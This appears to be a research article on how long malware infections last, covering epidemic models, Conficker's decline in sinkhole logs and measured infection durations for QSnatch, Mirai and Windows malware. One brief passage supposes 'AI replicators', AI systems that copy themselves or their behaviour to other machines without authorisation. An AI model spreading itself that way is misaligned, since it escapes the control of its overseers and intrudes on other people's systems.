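# Heavy-tailed and uneven removal times in models of persistent malware

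## What epidemic models assume about the removal of malware

Malware is software that harms or takes over computers, and some of it spreads from machine to machine by itself. Since the early 1990s researchers have described this spread with models from the study of infectious disease, with a computer (the host) in place of the patient and cleaning in place of recovery. Such a model requires the rate at which an infected host infects others and the length of time it continues to do so. This length of time, called the removal time, runs from infection until someone cleans the host, replaces it or switches it off for good.

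Most models assume that every infected host has the same constant chance of removal per day. In practice, removal times are often less even, with many infections ending within days and a few lasting for years, as happened with Conficker, a worm that began to spread in 2008. The assumption affects predictions of whether malware can sustain itself, how many machines it will occupy if it does, and how long it takes to disappear.

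### The SIR and SIS models

*Epidemic processes in complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues, 2015) reviews the two basic epidemic models. Both include susceptible hosts, which can catch the infection, and infected hosts, which can pass it on. In the SIR model (susceptible, infected, removed), a cleaned host becomes immune, for instance because its owner has closed the security hole that let the malware in. In the SIS model (susceptible, infected, susceptible), a cleaned host can catch the same malware again.

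Write s, i and r for the shares of hosts that are susceptible, infected and removed. The infection rate β is the number of hosts that one infected host would infect per day if all the others were susceptible. The removal rate γ is the chance per day that an infection still present ends. If any host can infect any other, the SIR equations are:

ds/dt = −βsi
di/dt = βsi − γi
dr/dt = γi

In the SIS model the cleaned hosts flow back into the susceptible class:

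ds/dt = −βsi + γi
di/dt = βsi − γi

At the start nearly every host is susceptible, so s is close to 1 and the infected share changes at the rate (β − γ)i. It grows if β is larger than γ. This condition is usually written as R0 > 1, where R0 = β/γ is the basic reproduction number. R0 is the mean number of new infections that one infection causes when all other hosts are susceptible, because it causes β new infections per day for an average of 1/γ days. The value R0 = 1 is the persistence threshold, below which the infection dies out. If R0 is above 1, the infection can persist, though it may still disappear by chance while only a few hosts carry it.

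An SIR epidemic always ends because it uses up susceptible hosts. An SIS infection above the threshold can settle at an endemic level, where new infections and removals balance. Setting di/dt to zero gives s = 1/R0, so the endemic level is 1 − 1/R0. In *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani derive an equivalent formula for networks in which all hosts have about the same number of connections.

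In an organisation with 10,000 computers, an infection rate of 0.2 per day and a removal rate γ of 0.1 per day give a mean removal time of 10 days and an R0 of 2. At first, the number of infected computers doubles about once a week. Under SIS it levels off at 5,000. Those computers make 1,000 infectious contacts a day, half of them with susceptible computers, so the 500 new infections match the 500 removals. If staff clean computers faster and raise γ to 0.25 per day, the mean removal time drops to 4 days, R0 falls to 0.8 and the malware dies out.

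### Constant and uneven removal

Two functions describe removal times in more detail than γ does. The survival function S(t) is the share of infections that last longer than time t (the capital letter distinguishes it from the susceptible share s). The hazard h(t) is the removal rate at age t, that is, the chance per unit of time that an infection which has already lasted for t ends now. Each determines the other:

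h(t) = −S′(t)/S(t)
S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

If the hazard is a constant γ, then S(t) = e^(−γt), and removal times are exponentially distributed with mean 1/γ. This distribution is memoryless. Among infections that have reached age t, the share that lasts at least another u days is S(t + u)/S(t) = e^(−γu), which does not depend on t. An infection that began a year ago is therefore as likely to end tomorrow as one that began this morning. This is convenient because a modeller needs to know only how many hosts are infected, not how long each has been infected.

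A constant removal rate is also a strong empirical assumption, because it implies that infection times follow an exponential distribution. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues present the constant rate as a simplification, and note that for many diseases the infectious period clusters around a typical value, which an exponential distribution does not do. Ogura and Preciado (2016), in *Stability of SIS Spreading Processes in Networks with Non-Markovian Transmission and Recovery*, likewise point to recovery from influenza as a case where the exponential often fits poorly. Such clustering makes removal times less variable than an exponential distribution predicts, while a mixture of very short and very long infections makes them more variable.

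Removal times are heavy-tailed if S(t) falls more slowly than any exponential, so that the curve for any constant removal rate, however small, eventually drops below S(t) and stays there. For example, S(t) = (1 + t/10)⁻², with t in days, has a mean of 10 days, as in the office example, but its hazard is 2/(10 + t). The hazard falls from 0.2 per day at the start to 0.02 per day by day 90, so the longer an infection has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue.

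Removal is heterogeneous if hosts have different removal rates, even if each host's rate is constant. Suppose 90% of infections fall on hosts with a mean removal time of 5 days and 10% on neglected hosts with a mean of 55 days. The overall mean is again 10 days. The removal hazard across all infections still falls with age, because the quickly cleaned hosts drop out first and leave the neglected ones.

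| Removal times, all with a mean of 10 days | Over 10 days | Over 30 days | Over 90 days | Over one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 37% | 5.0% | 0.012% | about 1 in 7 quadrillion |
| Fast and slow hosts | 21% | 6.0% | 1.9% | 0.013% |
| Heavy-tailed | 25% | 6.3% | 1.0% | 0.071% |

The three rows are close together at 30 days, so counting only the infections left at the end of a month would barely distinguish them. At a year the constant rate is clearly different from the other two, which are harder to tell apart. The mix of fast and slow hosts leaves more infections than the remaining model at 90 days but fewer at a year, because the infections left by then are mostly on slow hosts, where they decline exponentially.

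"Heavy-tailed" describes the shape of the survival function for all infections together, while "heterogeneous" describes the hosts. Two groups of hosts with constant rates cannot produce a heavy tail, but a continuous spread of rates that reaches down to zero can. If the hosts' rates follow a gamma distribution (a bell-like curve with a long right side) with mean 0.2 per day and shape parameter 2, the survival function is exactly the one in the heavy-tailed row of the table. The survival curve alone therefore does not show whether hosts differ or all have the same falling hazard. This matters to defenders because they can look for a group of neglected machines to fix only if hosts differ.

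### Where the constant rate came from

Papers on the SIR model usually cite Kermack and McKendrick's *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics* (1927), but the model in that paper is more general than the one that now carries their name. They wrote that a patient's chances of recovery or death "vary from day to day during the course of ...", and they let both the removal rate and the infectivity depend on the time since infection. From the removal rate they calculated the share of patients still ill at each age of the infection, which is the survival function, and showed that the area under it is the average duration of a case. They also found that this general model has a threshold that depends on infectivity over the whole course of an infection.

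Kermack and McKendrick introduced constant rates partway through the paper, as a special case. They could not solve the general equation for the number of susceptible people as an explicit function of time. With constant rates, they could find an approximate formula for the course of an epidemic, and it roughly fitted the weekly plague deaths in Bombay from December 1905 to July 1906. They warned that none of the formula's assumptions strictly held, including constant rates throughout each rat's sickness, and that the fit should not be used to estimate the constants. Their later paper, *Contributions to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics IV*, again treats the rates as functions of the period of the disease, which may be constants "in particular cases".

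The special case nevertheless became the standard one. According to *Exact solution of the Kermack and McKendrick SIR differential equations* (2020), the constant-rate equations appear in nearly every book and course on epidemics. Diekmann, Inaba and Thieme (2025), in *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases*, complain that writers often cite the 1927 paper as if it introduced only the SIR model.

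Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM applied the constant rate to computers. *On the spread of viruses on the internet* (2016) credits them with suggesting SIS-type models for computer viruses. White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, describe the approach in words. Each day an infected machine has some probability of infecting another (the virus's "birth rate") and some probability that its user discovers the infection (the "death rate"), after which the machine is cleaned and can be infected again. In one of their simulations, with 100 machines, the birth rate was five times the death rate and the virus rose to a plateau, which the SIS formula would put at 80 machines. In another, the birth rate was 10% below the death rate, and the virus died out after reaching a few machines.

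The abstract of Kephart and White's *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) attributes the rarity of most known viruses partly to many of them falling below the model's threshold. But IBM's data could not directly test the model's assumption of a constant death rate. The company followed several hundred thousand PCs for six years and recorded the date and place of each incident, the virus, and the number of infected PCs and diskettes. These records show how common a virus was, but they lack the date each machine caught it, which is needed to calculate a removal time.

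One episode in the same paper fits a constant removal rate badly. In early 1992, news reports warned that the Michelangelo virus would destroy data on 6 March, and many people checked their computers. Reports of all kinds of viruses shot up in the two weeks before that date, because users found infections that had sat unnoticed for days or weeks. White and colleagues thought the search probably also cleaned machines whose owners might otherwise not have found the virus for a very long time. The surge shows that removal depended on the date, which is different from depending on the age of an infection. The remark about long-unnoticed infections comes closer to heterogeneous removal, but it is a guess, not a measurement.

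### How long a strain survives

The best-known early figures on the persistence of computer viruses measure how long strains stayed in circulation, rather than removal times. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001), in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, analysed 814 viruses in the prevalence reports of the trade journal *Virus Bulletin* from February 1996 to March 2000. For each type of virus, they calculated the share of strains still in circulation at a given time after their first appearance. This share fell sharply in the first two months, then declined exponentially, with a characteristic time of about 14 months for viruses that infect boot sectors or document macros and 6 to 9 months for viruses that infect program files.

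A strain survives as long as at least one host carries it. It can last 14 months through a chain of about forty ten-day infections, or because one forgotten machine stays infected the whole time. The exponential tail is therefore not evidence that hosts lose their infections at a constant rate. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani probably also underestimated how long strains last, because they counted only those that both appeared and vanished during the period they studied.

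Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani were puzzled that strains lived so long while infecting so few machines. Surviving viruses typically occupied about one computer in 1,000, or fewer. In the SIS formula, an endemic level of 0.001 requires an R0 of about 1.001, and it would be a strange coincidence if every successful virus were that close to the threshold. To resolve this, they placed the SIS model on a scale-free network, in which a few hosts have very many connections, and found that the threshold vanished and infections could persist at very low levels. They kept the constant cure rate. Their simulated strains showed the same sharp drop and exponential tail as the real ones, with a lifetime that depended on the spreading rate and the size of the network.

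### Choosing a replacement for 1/γ

The same equations can also describe AI replicators, which are AI systems that copy themselves, or spread their behaviour, to other machines or agents without authorisation. Removal time is defined for them as it is for any other infection, but nobody has yet measured it in the wild.

When removal is uneven, there is no single γ, and a modeller has to decide what should replace 1/γ. In the example of fast and slow hosts, the median infection lasts 4 days and the mean infection 10. If new infections arrive at a steady rate, the infections present on a random day last 65 days on average from start to finish, because longer infections are more likely to be present on any given day. If β is 0.05 per day, multiplying it by each of these times gives supposed R0 values of 0.2, 0.5 and 3.25. The malware dies out under the first two values and can persist under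 the third. *Impact of the infectious period on epidemics* (2017) uses the mean for a host that makes contacts at a constant rate in a well-mixed population, which here puts the malware below the threshold. But real hosts sit on networks, and defenders also want to know the endemic level and the time until the last infection ends. This leaves open which number should replace 1/γ, and when the choice changes the prediction.

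## Reading a botnet's decline: Conficker since 2008

The choice between median, mean and residual removal times matters only if infections last for very uneven lengths of time. Conficker's survival for more than fifteen years does not by itself prove that removal times have a heavy tail. The worm appeared in November 2008, its makers soon abandoned it, and defenders were still counting infected machines in 2024. With a constant removal rate and a mean of ten days, hardly any infection would last a year, but a constant rate can be slow enough for infections to last for years. The number of infected machines can also stay high for years even if no single machine stays infected that long.

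### The worm and its sinkholes

Conficker entered computers through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched in October 2008. A third of machines still lacked the patch the following January. A second version, released on 29 December 2008, also spread through USB sticks and through shared folders with weak passwords. The worm disabled Windows updates and popular antivirus products and blocked security websites, which removed the usual automatic ways of cleaning an infected machine.

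Every day each infected machine tried to contact 250 internet domains with random-looking names. The attackers needed to register only one of them to send new instructions. An alliance of companies and researchers, the Conficker Working Group, worked out the names in advance and registered or blocked them. The attackers responded with a version that generated 50,000 names a day and moved nearly a million computers to it, according to the Conficker Working Group (2010). In April 2009 they used the botnet (the network of infected machines) to sell fake antivirus software, and then largely abandoned it. *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019) cites the journalist Mark Bowden's explanation that the worm was probably the work of Ukrainian criminals, and that its growth had drawn so much attention that it became "too hot to use".

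The defenders pointed the captured domains at sinkholes, which are servers they ran to log every infected machine that made contact. Senki's *Conficker Working Group*, an archive of the group's material, reports more than seven million infected systems in late October 2009. The sinkholes cut these machines off from the attackers but did not stop the worm from copying itself to new ones.

### Six years of sinkhole logs

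Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used the sinkhole logs from February 2009 to September 2014 to find out what makes cleanup faster or slower. Conficker suited this purpose because its owners had lost control of it early. In most botnets, the number of infected machines depends on what both attackers and defenders do, but the researchers expected Conficker's to depend mainly on cleanup. They studied 62 countries: members of the OECD and the European Union, plus others with many Conficker or spam-sending machines.

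The logs contain IP addresses, not machines, and many internet providers change their customers' addresses. In Germany an address typically changed every 24 hours, while a Dutch subscriber could keep one for months, so one German machine could appear as several over a week. To limit this error, the researchers counted the unique addresses in each hour and averaged the hourly counts. An hourly count misses machines that are switched off or silent, but this does not affect the estimated speed of decline as long as the missing share stays the same. They left out India, where many customers shared an address, and Malaysia, where the data had gaps and swings lasting months. Because sinkholes sometimes went offline, they also discarded the 10% of weekly values furthest from the median of the surrounding two months. Finally, they divided each country's count by its number of broadband subscribers.

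They then fitted a curve in two parts to each country:

bots(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))) before the peak
bots(t) = H e^(−δ(t − t_P)) from the peak onwards

The first part is logistic growth, which is fast at the start and slows as the worm runs out of vulnerable machines. K is the ceiling it approaches, r the growth rate and t₀ the midpoint. The second part is exponential decay from the peak height H, reached at time t_P. The decay rate δ is the share of the infected population that disappears per week, after subtracting any new infections. The paper's symbol for it is γ, but it differs from the removal rate γ of a single infection.

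Infections peaked in most countries around the end of 2010, at a median of 0.1% of broadband subscribers. The median decay rate was 0.009 per week, at which the infected population shrinks by 37% a year and halves about every 18 months. The annual decline ranged from about 23% in the slowest countries to more than 50% in the fastest. The fitted curves followed the data closely, with R² (the share of the variation in the counts that the curve accounts for) between 0.95 and 1 in every country.

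Asghari and colleagues read the close fit as a sign that "bots get cleaned up at a constant rate and non-simultaneously". The longest detailed study of Conficker's decline thus supports the assumption of a constant cleanup rate, even though Conficker's long survival seems to refute it. Ten years of residual infections do not by themselves show a heavy tail. At a constant decline of 37% a year, about 1% of a population is left after ten years, which is some 70,000 machines if the population starts at seven million.

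The researchers also tried the SIR model and the Weibull curve, a formula from reliability engineering that can take heavy-tailed shapes. Both fitted worse than the two-part curve in almost all countries, and in some the parameter estimates were unstable. But the researchers fitted these alternatives to the whole rise and fall, where the two-part curve had an advantage because it can turn sharply at the peak. They report no fit of a heavy-tailed curve to the decline alone. They chose exponential decay for its simplicity and do not claim that its assumptions hold exactly.

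The declines form straight lines on a logarithmic scale, which is better evidence. From the end of 2010 to September 2014, a population shrinking by 37% a year falls to a little under a fifth of its peak. A heavy-tailed curve, (1 + t/a)⁻², scaled to start and finish at the same levels, would lie about 17% below the exponential halfway through. A gap that large should be visible in data this smooth, so the straight lines count against a strong heavy tail during those four years. A tail that becomes noticeable only when 5% or 1% of the machines are left would not have shown up by then.

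### Who stayed infected

Part of the decline came from people replacing old computers. Conficker could infect Windows XP and Vista but not, in practice, Windows 7, so every replacement removed a possible host. Asghari and colleagues compared the worm's decline with the fall in the market share of XP and Vista between January 2011 and June 2013. In many countries the worm declined more slowly than the market share did, so owners of infected machines were evidently less likely to upgrade than the average user.

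This suggests that infected machines differed from the rest, but it does not show how much they differed among themselves. Joe Stewart, a member of the original Working Group, gave Lemos (2016) a plausible account of the most persistent ones in *Venerable Conficker Worm Survives on Obsolete Legacy Systems*. He said their owners have old and often pirated copies of Windows, have turned off updates and see no reason to fix anything, so "we just have to wait for hard drive failure". If he is right, the removal rate of these machines depends more on the age of the hardware than on the age of the infection, and may rise as the disks wear out.

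Several governments and industry groups had tried to reach such owners through national anti-botnet centres, which pass sinkhole data to internet providers, have them notify infected customers, and offer help with cleaning. Asghari and colleagues found no visible effect. A test comparing decay rates in countries with and without a centre gave a p-value of 0.54, so chance alone would produce a difference at least as large more than half the time. Most infected machines were on the networks of the internet providers that the centres mainly work through, so limited reach did not explain the result. Participants in the German and Dutch schemes said they had sent Conficker data to providers, who may have ignored it because the botnet no longer seemed dangerous.

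Two North American providers that did warn their customers told the authors that some repeatedly ignored the warnings and others were reinfected soon after cleaning. The first group would produce long infections and the second a series of short ones, but a country's total count does not distinguish them.

### Counts after 2014

Nearly a million machines were still infected when the study ended. If the total had kept falling by 37% a year, about 110,000 would have been left by mid-2019, or about 290,000 at the slowest countries' rate of 23%. But in July 2019 Bekker reported an estimate of "as many as 500,000". A fall to 500,000 works out to only 14% a year, so if the estimate is correct, cleanup had slowed markedly.

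Bekker's figure is weak evidence. Bekker gives it while introducing Bowden's article in *The New York Times*, without a source, measurement date or method, and "as many as" makes it an upper estimate. It may come from the Working Group's sinkhole counts, which other writers had been quoting for years. In 2014, Seltzer reported the group's count for 1 July of that year as 1,148,345 unique IP addresses, and warned that the number of machines could be much larger or smaller. In October 2015, DomainTools' *Conficker and a Brief Tutorial on Working With SIE Channel 80 Sinkhole Data* reported that over 700,000 addresses were routinely seen. By June 2016, Lemos had a Working Group figure of about 600,000.

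These counts fell by an average of about 28% a year from July 2014 to June 2016. The rate is approximate because the later two counts are rounded and given without the length of time over which the group collected the addresses. It is still within the range that Asghari and colleagues had found for individual countries. For the count to be 500,000 in mid-2019, the decline would have had to slow to about 6% a year immediately after June 2016.

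In his 2015 tutorial, Joe St Sauver of the security company Farsight thought that the traffic from infected machines had "largely plateaued", but a decline of 37% a year would have been hard to notice without a long record. The data stream he described carried about 7 megabits per second and rose and fell by one or two megabits over each day. Such a decline would reduce it by less than 4% in a month, or about a quarter of a megabit per second.

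Antivirus companies' figures look flat too. Trend Micro's *Examining CONFICKER/DOWNAD's Impact on Legacy Systems* gives 288,374 detections for 2014, 298,000 for 2015 and more than 20,000 a month throughout 2016 and 2017. These are detections by the company's products on its customers' systems. An infected machine can set off many of them by repeatedly attacking its neighbours, and a machine without the product sets off none, however long it stays infected. The series does not follow the infected population, since detections fell 84% from 2013 to 2014, from 1,824,000 to 288,374, while sinkhole counts were falling by about a third.

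Such figures also change meaning as journalists repeat them. CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old* cites Trend Micro's research for "over 2.5 million successful infections in 2017". Trend Micro's own total of 2,564,618 is for 2012, and it counts detections. *After 12 Years, Malware's puzzling Nuisance Worm Conficker Refuses To Die* quotes up to 150,000 detections a month from another company, Bitdefender. This is higher than Trend Micro's 20,000 a month because the two companies have different customers and products, not because the worm recovered. SRI International (2009), a research institute, counted more than 4.7 million addresses that the first version of the worm had affected, but this total is cumulative and can only rise, so it cannot serve as a starting point for measuring decline.

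### Hong Kong from 2013 to 2024

One published series uses the same measure for more than a decade, though it covers only Hong Kong, which was not among the 62 countries. The Hong Kong Computer Emergency Response Team Coordination Centre (HKCERT) counts the unique addresses seen each day and reports the highest daily count in each quarter. The figures below come from HKCERT's *Hong Kong Security Watch Report Q1 2014* (2014), the Chinese-language *香港保安觀察報告 2019 第一季度* (2019) and *Hong Kong Security Watch Report 2024 Q1* (2024). The yearly rates are calculated from these counts.

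| Quarter | Conficker addresses in Hong Kong | Average yearly decline since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2013 | 4,014 | |
| January to March 2014 | 2,921 | 35% |
| January to March 2018 | 838 | 27% |
| January to March 2019 | 565 | 33% |
| January to March 2024 | 203 | 19% |

Hong Kong's Conficker count fell by a third in the year before Bekker's article, when the worldwide count supposedly stayed at half a million. The worldwide figure could still be right, since Hong Kong may have cleaned up faster than elsewhere, but Hong Kong's decline does not support a general standstill.

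The decline seems to slow after 2019. Had the count kept falling by 35% a year from 2013, only about 40 addresses would have been left in early 2024, a fifth of the actual number. Changes in the data may explain some of this slowing. In 2014 HKCERT's sources included a Conficker feed from the company Arbor Networks. By 2019 HKCERT took its botnet data only from the Shadowserver Foundation, which had tracked Conficker for the Working Group, and in June 2021 it introduced a new set of Shadowserver feeds. HKCERT warns against comparing its numbers directly. The last count was also 13% higher than the previous quarter's, so the estimated rate depends somewhat on where the series stops.

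The count of 203 addresses in early 2024, from Shadowserver's data, is recent but cannot be used to estimate a worldwide total. Shadowserver's *News & Insights* page on sinkholes, with entries up to November 2026, mentions a public dashboard of country-level data but gives no worldwide total for Conficker.

### How different rates slow the total

If the slowdown is real, a mix of groups with different constant rates of decline could produce it without a heavy tail, just as a mix of fast and slow hosts can. For example, three groups of equal size at the peak might shrink by 23%, 37% and 50% a year, roughly the rates for the slow, median and fast countries in the study by Asghari and colleagues. After ten years they would retain 7.3%, 1.0% and 0.1% of their machines. The average is 2.8%, nearly three times what a single group declining by 37% a year would retain.

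| Years after the peak | One group, declining 37% a year | Three groups, declining 23%, 37% and 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 63% |
| 2 | 40% | 41% |
| 4 | 16% | 19% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 2.8% |

The totals are almost identical for the first two years and differ by three percentage points after four. In the tenth year the mixed population is shrinking by only 25% a year, because 87% of the remaining machines belong to the slowest group.

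The same can happen within a country if households, offices and factories clean up their computers at different speeds. Trend Micro found that government, manufacturing and healthcare accounted for 34% of its detections of the main Conficker variant in 2016 and 41% in 2017. The increase is consistent with other sectors removing the worm faster, although detections are a poor measure of how many machines are infected.

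Mixing these three rates still does not explain the figure of 500,000. If a million infected machines in September 2014 were split equally among the three rates, about 146,000 would remain by mid-2019, compared with 110,000 at the single rate. A true count of half a million would require either a large group of machines whose numbers fell much more slowly than those of any country in the study, or a steady supply of new infections.

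### From a population to a single infection

A population count changes through both removals and new infections. In the SIR and SIS equations, the infected population grows at the rate βs − γ, so its decay rate is δ = γ − βs. The logs yield δ, but many pairs of γ and βs give the same δ.

If Conficker had stopped spreading by 2011, the median decay rate of 0.009 per week would equal the removal rate, and the mean removal time would be 111 weeks, or just over two years. If instead the removal rate was 0.1 per week and each infected machine infected 0.091 others per week, the mean infection would last ten weeks and cause 0.91 new ones, and the population would still shrink by 37% a year. The two cases produce identical curves, but the mean infection lasts eleven times as long in the first.

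In 2009 Dark Reading's *Conficker Showdown* reported that the count had held steady at around six million machines since the summer. Machines were still being cleaned in those months, but new infections made up for the removals. These infections may have continued even after the total began to fall. The customers who caught the worm again after cleaning are one sign of this. Sean Sullivan of the security company F-Secure gave another when he told Lemos that a single infected machine "will bang on all the others on the network".

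The count sets an upper limit on how many infections lasted, because the machines infected a year after the peak include every machine infected continuously since the peak, plus any newly infected ones. If the total has fallen to 63% of its peak, at most 63% of the infections present at the peak can have lasted another year, and the true share could be far lower.

Even without any new infections, the decline would reflect only the infections present when it began, and long infections are overrepresented among those. If nine in ten infections before the peak lasted three days and the tenth lasted two years, and new infections arrived at a steady rate, the short ones would account for less than 4% of the machines infected on any given day. Their removal would hardly affect the later curve, although they were 90% of all infections.

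Measuring removal times requires following the same machine from infection to removal. The Conficker logs record the time of each contact, but an address may stop appearing because someone cleaned the machine or switched it off for the weekend, or because the provider gave it a new address.

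## Measuring how long single infections last

To track a single infection, researchers need an identifier that stays with the host when its address changes. Internet providers can use customer numbers. In some peer-to-peer botnets, whose machines exchange commands without a central server, each copy of the malware generates its own identifier. Researchers can then take the time between an infection's first and last sighting as its duration. This is usually a little too short, because the infection may have begun before the first sighting and continued after the last. It can be far too short if the infection was still present when the study ended.

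### Unfinished infections

An infection is censored if researchers know only that it outlasted the observation period. Leaving such infections out makes removal look faster than it is, because long infections are the most likely to be unfinished. Pretending that they all ended on the last day of the study has the same effect. The Kaplan-Meier method avoids both errors by using each infection for as long as someone observed it. *Survival Analysis Part I* gives the formula:

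S(t) = product of (1 − dⱼ/nⱼ) over all removal times tⱼ up to t

Here dⱼ is the number of infections that end at age tⱼ, and nⱼ is the number still under observation just before that age. Each factor estimates the chance that an infection that reaches age tⱼ lasts beyond it. As *Censoring in Clinical Trials* explains, a censored case counts towards nⱼ until its observation ends, but never towards dⱼ.

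Suppose a provider follows five infected hosts. Three infections end, after 2, 5 and 20 days. The other two are still present when the study ends, at 8 and 60 days old.

| Host | Days observed | Outcome | Under observation just before | S(t) from then on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | removed | 5 | 4/5 = 80% |
| B | 5 | removed | 4 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| C | 8 | still infected | 3 | 60% |
| D | 20 | removed | 2 | 60% × 1/2 = 30% |
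| E | 60 | still infected | 1 | 30% |

The survival curve falls in steps, dropping only when an infection ends. Host C causes no step on day 8, but because it is no longer under observation, host D's removal on day 20 lowers the curve by half instead of a third.

The median is the age at which the curve first reaches 50% or less, which is 20 days here. Leaving out the two censored hosts would give 5 days, and counting both as removed would give 8. The mean is the area under the curve. The area up to day 60 is 25.4 days, and the mean is at least this long because host E is still infected. If host E's infection lasted ten years, the estimated mean would rise to about three years, but the median would still be 20 days.

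The method assumes that censored infections would have continued like other infections of the same age. This would be wrong if, for example, customers with neglected computers were more likely than others to change providers during the study.

### Comparing the mean and the median

At a constant removal rate γ, half of all infections are over when e^(−γt) = 1/2, at t = ln 2/γ. The mean duration is 1/γ, so the median is about 0.69 times the mean. A much lower ratio suggests many short infections and a few very long ones. In the earlier examples of uneven removal with a mean of 10 days, the median is about 4 days, compared with 6.9 days at a constant rate.

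A median-to-mean ratio close to 0.69 does not prove that the removal rate is constant, because survival curves of different shapes can have the same mean and median. A stricter check is to choose the constant rate that matches the survival curve at one age, then compare the curve that rate produces with the original at other ages.

### Three kinds of malware on a Dutch network

Rodriguez, Fukkink and colleagues (2022), in *Difficult for Thee, But Not for Me*, followed 760 infected customers of a Dutch internet provider from May 2020 to May 2021. Of these, 228 had QSnatch, which infects network storage devices made by QNAP, and 107 had Mirai, which infects cameras, video recorders and routers. The other 425 had Windows malware from about twenty families, including Conficker.

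Every day the Shadowserver Foundation sent the provider a list of infected addresses, which the provider matched to its customers. The researchers measured each infection from the first to the last day the customer appeared, and treated infections from the final 14 days of the study as censored. Because they tracked customers, two infected devices in one home counted as a single infection. A device reinfected soon after cleaning could also look as if it had been infected throughout.

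| Duration in days | QSnatch | Windows malware | Mirai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 108 | 36 | 19 |
| Median | 76 | 0 | 1 |
| Median at a constant rate with the same mean | 75 | 25 | 13 |
| A quarter lasted at least | 181 | 26 | 24 |
| Longest | 365 | 359 | 182 |
| Customers clean by the end | 91% | 97% | 100% |

On average, QSnatch infections lasted three times as long as Windows infections and more than five times as long as Mirai infections. The measured mean for QSnatch, 108 days, is an underestimate because 9% of the customers were still infected.

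A constant rate does not fit the Windows or Mirai data. At least half of the Windows infections have a duration of zero, meaning the customer appeared on only one day, yet a quarter lasted 26 days or more. If Mirai infections ended at a constant rate with a mean of 19 days, the chance that any of the 107 would last 182 days would be less than 1%. However, the Windows figures combine many malware families, so some of their unevenness may come from differences between families.

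The Kaplan-Meier curve for QSnatch falls faster in the first week than a constant removal rate predicts, although the summary statistics fit a constant rate closely. The median is within a day of the predicted value, and the standard deviation of 110 days is close to the mean, as in an exponential distribution. About 30% of infections survived for 180 days. A constant rate that matches this point is 0.0067 per day, with a mean of 150 days, and would leave 95% of infections after one week. The actual share was almost 80%. Chance would explain only about five percentage points of this fifteen-point difference in a sample of 228 customers.

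By the same check, a constant removal rate fits Windows malware even worse. About 10% of those infections lasted 180 days. At a constant rate, 91% would have lasted the first week, but only about half did.

After the first week, QSnatch's decline is close to exponential. The share of infections remaining fell from 80% on day 7 to 30% on day 180, a rate of 0.0057 per day, compared with 0.032 during the first week. At the lower rate, about 10% would remain after a year. At the end of the study year, 10% remained among the customers whom the researchers had not interviewed, and none among the 55 interviewees with complete records. The QSnatch data therefore show no sign of a heavy tail within the first year.

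The start of each infection is less certain than its end. Government agencies already knew of 7,000 devices with QSnatch in October 2019, seven months before the study began. If some of the Dutch devices were among them or were infected soon afterwards, the study recorded only the part of their infections that followed the first sighting. Long infections would be overrepresented among these infections, as with Conficker.

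### Why restarting a device removes Mirai but not QSnatch

Mirai normally runs only in a device's working memory, which empties when the power goes off. An owner can remove Mirai by unplugging a camera without knowing the camera was infected. The device remains vulnerable and can be reinfected when it comes back online.

QSnatch stores itself among the system files and changes the device's scheduled tasks, so it starts again after a reboot. It also changes the address the device uses to download new firmware and can block QNAP's own removal tool. QNAP's removal instructions had 84 actions, which the Dutch provider condensed into nine steps in an email to affected customers.

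QSnatch does not disappear by accident, so the length of an infection depended heavily on when the provider sent the warning. During the study the provider was moving to a new computer system, which delayed some warnings at random. Rodriguez and colleagues reconstructed the dates for 51 of the customers they interviewed. None had cleaned the device before the first warning, but 24 did so within two days of it. Nine of these 24 had been infected for 31 to 241 days because the warning came late. Another six customers received 11 to 18 warnings before they acted, and their infections lasted 128 to 273 days. Some overlooked the emails or suspected a scam, and one was abroad.

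For these customers, the removal rate was almost zero until the warning and then rose sharply. A model that includes only the age of the infection would not capture this change. The QSnatch curve is also specific to a provider that sends warnings and to customers who can follow them, since more than half of the interviewees worked in information technology. On a network without warnings, or among less experienced owners, the same malware could last much longer.

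### Testing quarantine and email

The Dutch study had no comparison group of customers who received no warning, but an earlier experiment did, reported in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019). The researchers randomly assigned customers of a medium-sized European provider who had Mirai infections to three groups. The provider put 40 customers in quarantine, where they could reach only 41 approved websites and saw a page explaining how to remove the infection. It emailed another 40 and told the remaining 43 nothing for 14 days. The researchers also observed customers on two of the company's other networks, which sent no warnings about such infections.

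They tracked the customers through Shadowserver's reports, decoy devices and a darknet, a set of unused internet addresses that records scans from infected machines looking for new victims. The last column of the table shows how many infections would remain after 14 days if the removal rate were constant and the median infection time were the same.

| Group | Customers | Median duration | Clean after 14 days | Still infected after 14 days | Still infected at a constant rate |
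|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 26 hours | 92% | 8% | 0.01% |
| Email | 40 | 74 hours | 77% | 23% | 4% |
| No warning | 43 | 66 hours | 74% | 26% | 3% |
| Cheaper consumer brand, no warning | 61 | 51 hours | 74% | 26% | 1% |
| Business network, no warning | 62 | 198 hours | 58% | 42% | 31% |

Quarantine shortened infections by a statistically significant amount compared with no warning (p = 0.036). Email had no detectable effect. Because a quarantined device can no longer attack most other hosts, its infectious period in an epidemic model can end before its owner removes the malware.

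Between 58% and 74% of the customers who received no warning were clean within two weeks. Restarts probably account for much of this. About 37% of infections in the randomised group without a warning appeared in the darknet data only once or twice and disappeared within an hour. Businesses restart their equipment less often, which may be why infections on the business network lasted longer.

In every group, more infections remained after 14 days than a constant removal rate would predict from the median. But the way the researchers counted long infections weakens this evidence of uneven removal. Because an infected device can go unnoticed for several days, they watched the customers for another 21 days and counted anyone who appeared infected again as having been infected all along. They counted 34 of the 220 customers in the experiment and a related observational study this way, which was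 nearly everyone they considered still infected after 14 days. Some of these customers may have had two short infections instead of one long one.

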